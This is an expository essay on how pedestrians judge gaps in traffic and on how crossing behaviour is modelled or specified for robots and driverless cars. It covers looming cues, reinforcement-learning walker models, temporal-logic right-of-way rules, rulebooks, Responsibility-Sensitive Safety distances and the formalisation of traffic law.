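### Looming, and the mistakes it causes

A car's *time to arrival* is its distance divided by its speed, or 5 seconds for a car 69 m away at 50 km/h. In studies of gap acceptance, people cross more often when this time is longer. Walkers can't directly measure a car's distance or speed, but they see its image grow as it approaches, which psychologists call *looming*.

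*Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic* (Tian, Markkula and colleagues, 2023) uses the growth rate of the approaching car's image as the pedestrian's main cue. A car of width *w* at distance *Z* takes up a visual angle of 2 arctan(*w*/2*Z*). If it approaches at speed *v*, the angle grows at a rate of *wv*/(*Z*² + *w*²/4). A faster car's image therefore grows more quickly at a given distance, but more slowly at a given time to arrival, because the car is further away and the growth rate falls roughly with the square of distance.

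The table applies the formula to the running example, using Tian and colleagues' car width of 1.95 m. The last column is for a walker who sets off whenever the looming rate is below 0.0056 radians per second, the right threshold for a 5-second crossing in front of a 50 km/h car.

| Car's speed | Distance when 5 s away | Looming rate when 5 s away | Shortest gap this walker accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
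| 30 km/h | 42 m | 0.0094 rad/s | 6.5 s |
| 50 km/h | 69 m | 0.0056 rad/s | 5.0 s |
| 60 km/h | 83 m | 0.0047 rad/s | 4.6 s |
| 80 km/h | 111 m | 0.0035 rad/s | 4.0 s |

This walker waits needlessly for slow cars and takes risks with fast ones. When a far-lane car arrives at 60 km/h, the walker is still 0.6 m from the far kerb. At 80 km/h, the walker is 1.5 m from the kerb, in front of the car. Real walkers err in the same direction. In several experiments, people accepted a given time gap more often when the car was faster, and *Modeling human road crossing decisions as reward maximization with visual perception limitations* (Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding of this effect in different age groups.

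Children may also fail to detect cars approaching at more than 20 mph (32 km/h), according to a 2011 study by the psychologists John Wann, Damian Poulter and Catherine Purcell, which measured how much looming children and adults need before they notice it. Older walkers are often more cautious, but if they use the same cue, they will still accept shorter gaps in front of faster cars. Someone who walks at 1 m/s, takes 7 seconds to cross and has set the threshold correctly for cars at 50 km/h would accept a gap of 5.5 seconds in front of a car at 80 km/h.

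In a stream of traffic, walkers also seem to compare gaps. Tian and colleagues added two rules to their model: a walker tends to refuse a gap if the approaching car looms at least as much as one the walker already refused to cross in front of, and tends to wait if the next car looms less. The rules significantly improved the model's predictions of people's choices in an immersive simulator. Both rules require very little computation, since the walker only has to remember one rejected gap and glance at one more car.

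### A bias that may be rational

Psychologists have usually described the speed effect as a bias in how people estimate time to arrival. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) suggests that it may be the best policy available to someone with human eyesight.

The data came from 280 trials in an earlier virtual-reality experiment. Twenty people stood at a zebra crossing on a two-lane road 5.85 m wide, while a car approached at 25 or 50 km/h from 2.3, 4.6 or 6.9 seconds away. In some trials the car kept its speed, and in others it braked to a stop 4 or 8 m short of the participant. Participants pressed a button when they felt safe to cross, and the headset then moved them across at 1.31 m/s.

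Every tenth of a second, the simulated walker decides whether to go. It receives the car's position with noise, which Wang and colleagues add to the angle between the horizon and the car as seen from a height of 1.6 m. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements over time, turns these readings into estimates of the car's position and speed. For a safe crossing, the walker scores 20 − 0.01*t* − *c*/*τ*, where *t* is the time taken, *τ* is the car's estimated time to arrival and *c* is how strongly the walker dislikes looming. If *c* is 10, the walker loses 2 points for starting when the car is an estimated 5 seconds away and 5 points for starting when it is an estimated 2 seconds away. A collision scores −20.

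A neural network uses reinforcement learning to learn when the walker should cross. The simulated walker tries crossing at various moments, and the network adjusts its estimate of the score that each choice brings. Training the full model took 45,000 practice crossings. Wang and colleagues call the resulting policy *boundedly optimal*, meaning the best policy for a walker with this eyesight and these rewards. They then chose the noise level and the value of *c* that best matched each participant.

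They looked for four patterns in the model's behaviour, and tested versions with only one of the two human features:

| Pattern in people | Noisy vision only | Dislike of looming only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept more gaps when the car is further off in time | Yes, weakly | Yes | Yes |
| Accept more gaps when the car is faster, at the same time to arrival | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cross sooner in front of a slow car that is yielding nearby | Partly | Partly | Yes |
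| Cross sooner when a yielding car stops further away | No | Yes | Yes |

With neither feature, the simulated walker crosses as soon as a gap is safe, which people don't do. Its average crossing times were off by 2.9 seconds, compared with 0.34 seconds for the full model and 0.36 seconds for a version that used the same two numbers for all 20 people.

The speed effect appears in the model only when vision is noisy. The model's penalty for looming can't produce the effect because this penalty depends only on time to arrival, unlike the growth rate in Tian and colleagues' formula. Wang and colleagues' best explanation is that, for the same true time to arrival, the model's estimates are more scattered for slow cars. More scatter makes it more likely that the car will arrive sooner than estimated, so more caution is warranted.

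The modellers admit that they can't fully explain this result, and the greater scatter for slow cars is itself puzzling. If the angle is wrong by a tenth of a degree, the slow car, 32 m away, can seem about 1 m too close, and the fast car, 64 m away, about 4 m too close. These errors amount to about 0.15 and 0.3 seconds of travel time, so noise in distance alone should make the fast car harder to judge. The extra scatter for slow cars presumably comes from the speed estimate. The filter starts each trial with the same uncertainty about either car's speed, roughly 3.5 m/s, which is half the slow car's speed but only a quarter of the fast car's. If this is the cause, the result depends partly on how uncertain the modellers assumed walkers are before they look, as well as on the limits of eyesight.

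Whether the behavior is rational also depends on the rewards. The model scores every collision at −20, although being hit at 50 km/h is far more dangerous than being hit at 25. A penalty that rose with speed would tend to reduce the effect. Wang and colleagues set the main rewards by hand, and in their small dataset the effect of speed on how many people accepted the gap just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057 and 0.077), though its effect on crossing times was clear at 4.6 seconds. Their result shows that a policy that looks biased can be the best one under some plausible limits, but not that people's actual habits are as safe as they could be.

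The trained network answers quickly, but only after thousands of simulated crossings have been run to determine what its answers should be. Van Rooij and colleagues objected that answers prepared in advance would have to cover situations nobody has met. The model avoids this objection because the experiment included only 14 situations.

### From one decision to a whole crossing

Evidence-accumulation models offer another account of the decision to cross, focused on its timing. Noisy evidence pushes a running total up or down, and the walker sets off when the total reaches a boundary. In the standard version, the total *D* changes by d*D* = *v* d*t* + *σ* d*W* in each short time d*t*, where *v* is the strength of the evidence and *σ* d*W* is random noise. The standard version keeps *v* constant during a decision, but nearly all the traffic models let it change, for example as a car gets closer.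 The modeller specifies this process directly and fits it to data, whereas Wang and colleagues specify only the eyesight and the rewards and obtain the policy through learning.

*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 papers that apply accumulation models to traffic, six of them on pedestrians. Several comparisons favour accumulation over a fixed delay or threshold, but accumulation models don't consistently beat other kinds. Five of the six pedestrian papers compared accumulation models only with each other. The sixth found that an accumulation model, reused without refitting, matched people in fewer conditions than a simple choice model with a perceptual threshold. The reviewers had co-written 23 of the 28 papers, so this lukewarm assessment comes from people who work on these models themselves. One of the pedestrian studies, from 2025, also recorded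 brain activity. The recordings were a better fit for an accumulated total driven by the expected benefit of crossing than for one driven by time to arrival. This gives some support to the idea that pedestrians weigh rewards, as in the bounded-optimal models.

Later models cover more than a single decision to cross or wait. In *Modeling Pedestrian Crossing Behavior*, Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024) added the effort of walking and let the simulated walker choose a new speed at every step. By trading off time against effort, the model reproduced how people in a walking simulator adjusted their speed to the car.

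The most ambitious successor is *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026). Every 0.3 seconds, its simulated walker chooses whether to stop, walk, run or step back. It receives noisy information about only the two nearest approaching cars in each lane, and only within 70 m. After training in an urban driving simulator, it reproduced ten patterns reported in people. For instance, it hesitates more in heavy traffic, sometimes abandons a crossing, and switches from crossing in one go to crossing lane by lane. The designers didn't program these behaviours separately, so their appearance is good evidence that a few limits and rewards can produce much of what walkers do.

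One of the ten is impatience. After a long wait, the simulated walker accepts the kind of gap it had been refusing. It is less clear whether people do this consistently. Tian and colleagues cite studies in which people who waited longer were *more* cautious, and an analysis of many studies that found too little evidence for a linear relationship.

The simulated walker also crosses much less safely than a person. Over 10,000 crossings, it reached the other side 82.3% of the time, gave up or ran out of time in 10.2%, and collided with a vehicle in 7.5%. The simulator's standard pedestrian collided in 23.3%. Even at the 7.5% rate, someone who crosses four streets a day would be hit about twice a week. The 70 m limit may be part of the problem. At the model's walking speed of 1.2 m/s, crossing the 7 m street takes 5.8 seconds, but a car at 50 km/h covers 70 m in 5. The simulated walker can therefore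 detect no cars when there isn't enough time to cross. Matching patterns are thus little evidence of safety, and a robot that copied this policy would not be fit for a real street.

### Robots at the kerb

A robot's sensors and body differ from a person's, so it can't simply use people's rules for crossing. In *Why did the Robot Cross the Road?*, Radwan, Winterhalter and colleagues (2017) at the University of Freiburg tried to have a robot learn its own rules. They parked a robot with laser scanners and radar at three crossings, two with traffic lights and one a zebra crossing. They cut the recordings into about 1,270 five-second samples, and people labelled each one safe or unsafe to cross.

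Labelling was difficult because, in the same situation, some people would cross and others would wait. One person's answer could also vary with the type of crossing and the width of the street. The labels therefore record a person's judgement, not whether a robot would have got across.

The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its input was the distance, speed and angle of each tracked object during the five seconds. Radwan and colleagues trained it on the crossings with traffic lights and tested it on the zebra crossing. Of the samples it classed as safe, 98.6% were labelled safe, and it found 82.8% of the safe samples. They also tested a rule, much like McCarthy's, of waiting if any object is less than 10 seconds away. Such a rule works well for a car of known speed, but on the output of real sensors only 65.6% of its "safe" classifications were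 right.

The 10 seconds were roughly the time the robot needed to cross. The designers say it could account for vehicles up to 100 m away, but a car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 7.2 seconds. In traffic at that speed, the robot would have to rely on a signal or on drivers braking. In one failure, a car came out of a side street beyond the sensors' range and appeared only at the end of the sample. The classifier labelled the crossing safe, probably because the late detection looked like a sensor error.

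Radwan, Burgard and Valada (2018), in *Multimodal Interaction-aware Motion Prediction for Autonomous Street Crossing*, tested the classifier that had done well at the zebra crossing on eight new recordings, and its overall accuracy fell to 75.4%. Their new system, which used neural networks to read traffic lights and predict where everyone nearby would go next, reached 86.2%. Motion prediction alone gave 85.4%, while the traffic light alone gave 54.6%. About one in twelve of the new system's "safe" verdicts was wrong, and about one in seven at another busy junction that wasn't in the dataset. The system also made some overcautious errors. It classed one crossing as unsafe because of a car on the far side of a traffic island, since its input didn't include the island.

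By 2025, delivery robots from companies such as Starship Technologies, Serve Robotics and Coco were routinely crossing public streets. Remote staff can watch through the cameras and take over when the software can't determine what to do. This restores human judgement, but the person relies on a video link, and with a half-second delay, an approaching car at 50 km/h is about 7 m closer than it looks on the screen.

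Waiting is the safe choice in every gap acceptance model, but some reported failures involve robots that stood still in the wrong place. In 2019 the University of Pittsburgh suspended a trial of Starship's robots after Emily Ackerman, a student who uses a wheelchair, reported that one had blocked the kerb ramp she needed to get out of the road. In January 2026 a train in Miami hit a delivery robot that had stopped on the tracks. A person at the kerb moves aside for a wheelchair without thinking of it as part of crossing the street, but a robot's designers have to include this in the task, which complicates the simpler problem.

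### When other people respond

The main objection to this view is that gap acceptance leaves out drivers' reactions to pedestrians, which pedestrians count on. In the 2024 experiment and model, the car moved the same way whatever the pedestrian did.

A robot that ignores these reactions can get stuck. Suppose cars pass the kerb every 8 seconds at 50 km/h, which puts them 111 m apart, and a robot needs 7 seconds to cross. Every gap is long enough. But if the robot allows for the next driver speeding up to 60 km/h, it needs 117 m of clear road and never leaves the kerb. In *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the *freezing robot problem*. In a dense crowd, a cautious planner finds every path unsafe and stops, or makes pointless detours. They argued that better predictions of each person's path can't solve the problem, because there may be no free path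 until somebody makes room. People get through crowds by expecting others to step aside a little, and the robot's plan has to include that expectation. Radwan and colleagues report that Trautman and Krause's method of predicting these joint movements found safer and shorter paths than the pedestrians had taken.

The opposite problem arises when one side can count on the other completely. Adam Millard-Ball's *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) describes the crossing as a game of chicken. The walker can go or wait, and the driver can carry on or yield. Each would rather the other gave way, but if neither does, the walker is badly hurt. Suppose crossing now is worth 1 point to the walker, waiting is worth 0, and being hit is worth −10,000. Stepping out is then the better choice only if the chance that the driver fails to stop is below about one in 10,000. Human drivers may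 be distracted, drunk or aggressive, so walkers usually wait. If a driverless car is certain to stop, stepping out is always better.

Millard-Ball concludes that pedestrians could step out in front of such cars with impunity. That might make city centres better places to walk, but it would slow the cars, and people might prefer to keep driving themselves. Cities might also respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking. The argument assumes that pedestrians can tell which cars are driverless and are sure that those cars will stop. But a car travelling at 50 km/h can't stop in time for someone who steps out 10 m ahead, however cautious its software. A delivery robot crossing the street is in the opposite position, because a driver who knows that it will always wait has no reason to slow down for it.

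The 2026 model by Wang and colleagues shows a hint of the same effect. During its main training, drivers didn't yield to the walker. When the designers continued the training with drivers who yielded much more, the simulated walker hesitated, ran and stepped back less, and mostly just walked across. The traffic was also slower and lighter, so not all of the change can be attributed to yielding.

A proper model of the interaction has to let both sides learn. Wang, Dogar and Markkula trained a simulated walker and driver together, each adapting to the other, and compared them with recordings from a real crossing without signals (*Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, 2025). With perfect vision and no penalty for effort, the simulated walkers rushed across and always went first. With human-like limits on both sight and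 movement, some drivers yielded, and walkers looked towards the car when it mattered. The simulated paths were then on average 2.9 m from the real ones, compared with 5.9 m for a model that imitated the recordings.

But in the cases where the real car had gone first, the model still usually had the walker go first. It therefore often got wrong who gives way, which is the subject of Millard-Ball's game. The study also covered only one walker and one car at a time, and it used the same recordings for fitting and testing. So interactive models can explain fairly well how two parties adjust to each other, and they offer a way out of freezing, but they don't yet reliably predict who will go first. People often don't have to predict this, because a signal or a right of way has settled it before they arrive.

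## The view that formal rules in a limited domain are enough

A written right-of-way rule settles who goes first without explaining how pedestrians judge gaps. People who hold the third view want to specify machines in the same way. They think the maker of a driverless car or delivery robot needs precise requirements only for that machine and the conditions in which it will operate, not a description of everything people do at a kerb.

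Those conditions are the machine's *operational design domain*. For a car on the 7 m street, the domain might be mapped two-lane roads with a 50 km/h speed limit, in daylight, on dry asphalt. The car needs no rules for driving on snow or motorways, because it must not drive on either. *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from the *target operational domain*, which is the conditions the vehicle will actually meet where it is deployed.

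Within the domain, engineers can use formal methods, mathematical techniques for stating requirements and proving that a design meets them. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) divides the requirements into safety ("bad things never happen") and liveness ("good things will eventually happen"). A design is correct only in the sense that it meets these requirements, so nobody has to define good driving in general.

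They argue that testing alone misses faults that arise when parts that each work correctly interact. In one example, a vehicle had a path planner, a safety system that braked if the vehicle strayed from its path near an obstacle, and a steering controller that limited how fast the wheels turned at low speed. Each part worked, but on a tight turn into traffic, facing a concrete barrier, the vehicle couldn't steer quickly enough and strayed towards the barrier. The safety system braked, the lower speed tightened the steering limit, and the vehicle could end up stuttering in the middle of the junction. Formal analysis traced this to an unlucky choice of parameters.

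Wongpiromsarn and colleagues also state that the main limit of such proofs is that they apply to a model of the machine, not the machine itself. They add that writing requirements formally is useful even without a proof, because it exposes conflicting requirements before anyone builds the car.

### Writing one rule

Take the rule "yield to a pedestrian at a crossing". *Temporal logic* is a formal language for statements about what must hold over time. Its building blocks are predicates, which are true or false at each moment, joined by "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). It adds operators such as **G** (always), **F** (eventually) and **U** (until). A first attempt at the rule needs only two predicates:

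`G( in_road → ¬on )`

One possible formal rule is that no part of the car may be on the crossing while a pedestrian is on it. This is precise, but it prohibits some acceptable driving and permits some bad driving. A car that is already halfway across when someone steps on at the far kerb violates the rule even if it was driven properly, while a car that drives past a person waiting at the kerb without stopping complies with it.

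A better version needs more predicates, with a definition for each:

| Predicate | True when |
|---|---|
| in_road(p) | any part of pedestrian p is on the crossing |
| waiting(p) | p is on the pavement within 1 m of the crossing |
| intends(p) | p means to cross now |
| on | any part of the car is over the crossing |
| before | the front of the car has not reached the crossing |
| can_stop | the car is before the crossing, by at least its stopping distance |

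The car owes p the right of way when p is in the road, or is waiting and intends to cross. The rule then becomes, for every pedestrian p:

`G( owed(p) ∧ can_stop → (¬on W ¬owed(p)) )`

Whenever the car owes p the right of way and can still stop, it stays off the crossing until it no longer owes p the right of way. The operator **W** is a "weak" until. The ordinary until, **U**, would also require the wait to end eventually, so the car would break the rule if p stood in the road forever.

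Suppose the car needs 35 m to stop. If somebody walks up to the crossing when the car is 50 m away, the car has to wait. If somebody steps into the road when the car is 20 m away, under the formula the car may carry on without braking. The formula needs a second clause that requires the car to brake whenever someone is in the road ahead and it is too late to stop before reaching them.

The rule also needs exceptions, such as when a pedestrian waves the car on. The wave lasts a second, but a car 50 m away takes 3.6 seconds to arrive, so the rule must take the wave into account after it ends. The operator **S** (since) makes this possible. The formula `waiting(p) S waves_on(p)` is true if pedestrian p has waved and has stayed at the kerb ever since. The wave releases the car only from its duty to p, not from its duty to a child standing beside p.

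A police officer may be directing traffic. A signal to go cancels the claims of people waiting at the kerb, but it can't entitle the car to hit somebody who is still in the road. A signal to stop creates a duty even when there are no pedestrians. Finally, if an emergency vehicle approaches with its siren on, the car must pull over and stay there until it has gone. With all three exceptions, the rule looks like this:

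```
owed(p) = in_road(p) ∨ ( waiting(p) ∧ intends(p) ∧ ¬officer_go
                         ∧ ¬( waiting(p) S waves_on(p) ) )

1.  G( owed(p) ∧ can_stop → (¬on W ¬owed(p)) )
2.  G( in_road(p) ∧ before ∧ ¬can_stop → braking )
3.  G( officer_stop ∧ can_stop → (¬on W officer_go) )
4.  G( siren ∧ ¬officer_go → F[within 10 s]( pulled_over W ¬siren ) )
```

The rule has grown from two predicates to twelve, and it still has faults. If the officer signals stop and then goes home, clause 3 keeps the car off the crossing forever. Fixing this requires a thirteenth predicate for whether the officer is still on duty.

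Hand-written driving software grows in the same way. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a simple decision-making program with fewer than five states, such as "follow the lane" or "wait at the junction". They say that handling the corner cases might turn it into at least three interacting programs with more than 20 states each. They call the result, which has over 8,000 combined states, almost impossible to analyse or debug. Defenders of formal methods see this as a reason to write the requirements separately and check the program against them. The four clauses above fit on a page, and an engineer can read each one alone.

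*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes a framework that keeps exceptions manageable by layering them above a base rule. For example, the base rule might be "do not cross a solid line", and an exception might allow the car to cross the line with caution to pass a stalled vehicle. A monitor can then record that the car broke the base rule and which exception justified it.

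### Rules that conflict

Clauses 1 and 4 can contradict each other. Suppose the car has stopped for a slow walker who needs 12 seconds to cross, and an ambulance comes up behind. Parked cars line the kerb, so the only free place to pull over is beyond the crossing. Clause 4 gives the car 10 seconds to pull over, but clause 1 forbids it to move for 12, so it cannot satisfy both.

Official rules conflict too. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues cite two driving handbooks from Singapore. One advises drivers to leave a metre when passing a parked vehicle, and the other forbids them to cross a solid double white line. If a vehicle is badly parked beside such a line, a driver may have to break one of these rules or wait behind the parked vehicle.

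In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) rank the rules and let the planner resolve conflicts as they arise, as many others in the field do. Engineers could instead write an exception for every conflict in advance, but ten exceptions that may or may not apply make 1,024 combinations. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues call listing them all cumbersome and often intractable.

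Ranking works better if the car can also measure how badly it breaks a rule. In *signal temporal logic*, this measure is called robustness. For the requirement "always stay more than 1 m from pedestrians", a car that gets no closer than 1.4 m scores +0.4, and one that passes at 0.7 m scores −0.3. The score for an "always" rule is its value at the worst moment of the trip, while an "eventually" rule uses the best moment.

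A *rulebook*, which Andrea Censi and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a ranked set of rules, each of which gives a trajectory a violation score, with zero for full compliance. Trajectory *x* is at least as good as trajectory *y* if, for every rule on which *x* does worse, *x* does better on some higher-ranked rule. Designers may rank two rules equally, or leave them unranked against each other when they can't say which matters more.

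The original rulebooks could evaluate a trajectory only after everybody had finished moving. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, March 2026) extended them to planning. Each rule has a risk measure, such as the average or the worst case, and a threshold. The rule's score is the amount by which the risk exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't.

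The example is a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with pedestrians on the pavement beside its lane 25 m ahead. There are four scenarios:

| What the pedestrians do | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nobody enters the road | 98% |
| Someone enters whatever the car does | 0.1% |
| Someone enters if the car slows at all, taking this as an invitation | 0.9% |
| Someone enters only if the car slows by more than 3 m/s² | 1% |

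There are also four rules. Avoiding collisions with pedestrians ranks first, scored by the square of the speed at impact. Keeping to the lane comes second, scored by metres of deviation. Keeping traffic flowing and keeping passengers comfortable share the bottom, unranked against each other. The car has four options:

| Option | Chance of hitting someone | Collision score if it does | Lane | Flow | Comfort |
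|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow gently, at 1 m/s² | 1% | 175 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Brake hard, at 4.5 m/s² | 0 | – | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Keep going, 1 m to the side | 0 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Slowing gently makes a collision ten times as likely as keeping going does, even though it looks prudent. This is because more people step out when the car slows, and it can't stop for them. The average collision score is 1.75 for slowing gently and 0.225 for keeping going.

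Which option ranks first under the rulebook depends on the designers' choices. If they accept a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car keeps going, since that option breaks no other rule. If they accept only a lower chance, the car brakes hard, unless they also tolerate a metre of deviation from the lane, in which case it moves over. Slowing gently can rank first if they judge by the worst case and set the threshold between 175 and 225. That would mean tolerating an impact at 48 km/h but not one at 54, which is hard to defend.

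Wongpiromsarn accepts that there is no universally best trajectory and argues that the rulebook's value lies in showing regulators why the car chose as it did. That is an advantage over a planner that combines everything into one score. But in the example, the car commits to one of four plans and doesn't react if somebody steps out. None of the four rules concerns hitting another vehicle, although the example was prompted by a crash in Romania in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving around a person who had fallen into the road.

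### Whose ranking?

Somebody has to choose how to order the rules. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 driving rules as formulas or scoring functions and counted more than 10³⁵ possible orderings. To make the choice manageable, they sorted the rules into seven groups, such as "safety-critical" and "passenger comfort", and ranked the groups.

Chang and colleagues then compared their rulebook's ranking with people's preferences between pairs of trajectories in 92 traffic scenarios. The ranking matched the overall preference about 81% of the time. That is close to the best anyone could expect, because the typical person agreed with the overall preference only about 84% of the time. When the researchers tuned the order of the rule groups separately for each scenario, the match rose to 86%, which suggests that people don't apply one fixed ranking everywhere.

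In one scenario, several pedestrians come close to the car. The standard rulebook favours swerving to give them more room, but most people preferred the car to hold its course, apparently because the pedestrians had caused the problem and a sudden manoeuvre would be harder to predict.

Small changes in wording also matter. One rule requires the whole car to stay on the correct side of the road. When Chang and colleagues checked only the car's centre point, the rulebook's ranking changed for 69 pairs of trajectories, and agreement with people fell to 79%.

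Five of the 19 rules concern pedestrians and cyclists: don't hit them, keep enough time before a possible collision, slow down visibly when approaching them, and leave enough space on and off the road. No rule covers traffic lights or who has right of way at a crossing. So the 81% is good evidence that ranked rules can capture much of what people want from a car's path, but it doesn't test the rule built above.

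Formal rules can also be used to test machines that weren't built from rules. Chang and colleagues tested two simulated drivers, a simple path-follower and one trained by reinforcement learning, while a search program looked for difficult conditions. In ordinary scenarios with pedestrians, the path-follower broke at least one rule in 86% of runs and the trained driver in 98%. Such tests are also getting easier to write. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft the formulas from plain descriptions, and got at least one valid test scenario for 11 of 16 types of pre-crash situation.

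### A formula for a safe distance

Evaluating the predicate "can_stop" requires a calculation. The best-known method comes from *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017. They wanted rules under which a car never causes a crash, even if other people sometimes crash into it. If every road user followed the rules, there would be no crashes.

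The minimum gap between a car and whatever is ahead of it in the same lane is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

or zero if that comes out negative. Here *v* is the car's speed, *ρ* is its response time, *a* is the most it might accelerate before responding, and *b* is the braking it can be relied on to achieve afterwards. The vehicle ahead is moving at speed *u* and can brake at *B* at most. The formula assumes the worst on both sides: the car behind speeds up until it responds and then brakes only moderately, while the one ahead brakes as hard as it can.

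Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). It accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s². During the response, the car covers 6.9 m at its original speed and another 0.25 m by accelerating. It is then moving at 14.9 m/s and needs 27.7 m to stop. The last term is zero because the obstacle isn't moving, so the total is about 35 m. At 60 km/h it would be about 48 m.

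If the obstacle is instead a car also travelling at 50 km/h that can brake at 8 m/s², the minimum gap falls to about 23 m. German law requires only a "sufficient distance". Manas and colleagues describe how researchers made that precise using court decisions and the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speedometer reading, which gives 25 m at 50 km/h. The formula's result is close to that figure, so in this case it agrees rather well with the law and the courts.

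Pedestrians are more difficult because they come from the side. RSS assumes a reasonable maximum speed for each pedestrian, including any the car can't see yet. Suppose a parked van hides the kerb, and anyone who steps out has to cover 2 m of visible road before reaching the car's path. The car holds its speed for 0.5 seconds before it responds, then brakes at 4 m/s². The table gives the highest speed at which the car can either stop in time or already be past.

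| Assumed top speed of a pedestrian | Warning the car gets | Car's highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 2 s | 43 km/h |
| 1.4 m/s | 1.4 s | 27 km/h |
| 2 m/s | 1 s | 14 km/h |
| 4 m/s | 0.5 s | none |

A child can easily run at 4 m/s. If the designers assume that speed, the car can never pass the van. If they assume 1.4 m/s, the car can pass at 27 km/h, but a child who runs out will be moving faster than assumed, so the car can hit the child without breaking its rules. The formula is exact, but choosing the speed to put into it means judging which risks drivers may reasonably take. Salem and colleagues note that a 2022 engineering standard gives a minimum set of such assumptions about how road users move, which regulators or manufacturers are expected to refine.

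### How much traffic law is in formal form?

Manas and colleagues say that most researchers have formalized only part of a traffic code, such as the rules for motorways or simple junctions. They describe encoding the full code of even one jurisdiction as daunting, particularly because laws change.

Language models have sped up the work of translating traffic law into formal rules. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, used them to translate Virginia's driving laws into temporal logic. Earlier researchers had found that 114 of the code's 207 numbered sections apply to automated driving, and had written formulas for six by hand. The remaining 108 sections averaged 273 words each.

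The system, NeuroSTAR, starts from 352 predicates that a language model compiled from the code. Two language models, each run at two levels of randomness, then write four candidate formulas for a section. Ordinary software converts each formula into a small machine that accepts or rejects sequences of events, and finds short sequences on which the candidates disagree. A language model reads the law and judges whether each disputed sequence is legal. The candidates are revised using these judgements, and the process repeats until they settle.

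In a preliminary comparison, the four candidates had the same meaning for only 25% of the Virginia sections, compared with 87% of the entries in an existing set of robot instructions averaging nine words. 107 of the 108 sections had a final formula, though one of those formulas was trivially true.

For each of the other 106 sections, the software produced a shortest possible sequence of events that breaks the formula, and human raters decided whether it also breaks the law. They judged that it did for 89 sections, or 83.9%. Saha and colleagues note that passing this check is necessary but not sufficient for a formula to be correct. Because the check uses only one sequence per formula, and that sequence always breaks the formula, it can expose a formula that forbids something legal but not one that permits something illegal.

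This matters for their own main example, the law on approaching emergency vehicles. When such a vehicle approaches and no officer is directing traffic, the formula requires the driver to *eventually* stop at the edge of the road and stay there until the vehicle has passed. The formula places the conditions about the officer and the emergency vehicle correctly, but "eventually" sets no time limit, whereas the law requires drivers to pull over as quickly as conditions permit. A driver who ignores an ambulance and parks at the kerb at the end of the trip therefore satisfies the formula, because the ambulance has already passed.

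The most common failure was a missing predicate. The law on aggressive driving lists behaviours such as speeding and following too closely, but the formula uses a single predicate, "aggressive driving", to forbid them all. The formulas often left out the law's distances and speeds for the same reason. NeuroSTAR is strong evidence that temporal logic can express the logical structure of most traffic laws, including "unless" and "until", but much weaker evidence that the resulting formulas are ready for a car to follow.

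### Knowing when the rules apply

A specification for a limited domain protects people only while the machine is inside that domain, and the machine may have to determine for itself whether it is. The 35 m above assumes braking of 4 m/s², a reasonable figure for dry asphalt. On ice, the car might brake at only 1 m/s², and the same formula gives 118 m. If the car first detects the ice when it brakes for a pedestrian 40 m ahead, it has already left its domain and cannot stop in time.

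Defenders can reply that designers should choose boundaries that are easy to check. A car can compare its position with a map, its clock with the time of sunset, and the air temperature with a cautious limit such as 5°C. A delivery robot that follows one route across two known crossings has an even simpler domain, and its operator can inspect the route every morning. If it is unclear whether the machine is still within its domain, it can safely slow to a stop.

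This works for boundaries that change slowly or stay in one place. It works less well for police officers, who usually appear because something unexpected has happened, and whose hand signals have already prompted recalls. Stopping isn't always safe either, as with the delivery robot that halted on railway tracks in Miami. A rule to stop when in doubt therefore needs further rules about where to stop, and these must hold outside the domain as well as inside it.

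Listing everything in the domain is also hard. Salem and colleagues note that software can check whether a set of rules is consistent, but not whether the people who wrote it missed something. They recommend writing down each assumption and monitoring the cars in service for evidence that it is wrong.

### What "intends to cross" leaves out

The earlier formula treats `intends(p)` as though the car could look it up. German law uses the same predicate when it requires drivers to let pedestrians cross if they foreseeably intend to use the crossing. Salem and colleagues tried to write this rule for a machine, using a method they call Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis. Lawyers and engineers first work through the law in ordinary language, recording each assumption, and then translate the result into logical rules about the objects in a scene.

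Under their rules, there is a valid crossing if the car detects the right signs and markings and is near them. A pedestrian near a valid crossing counts as intending to cross, and the car then stops.

In the first scenario, a pedestrian walks straight onto the crossing and the car stops as it should. In the second, the pedestrian crosses the road a little before the crossing, between it and the car. The pedestrian isn't "near the crossing" as the rules define it, so the car doesn't infer an intention to cross, keeps its speed and hits the pedestrian. The collision happens even though the rules are logically consistent and the car follows them exactly.

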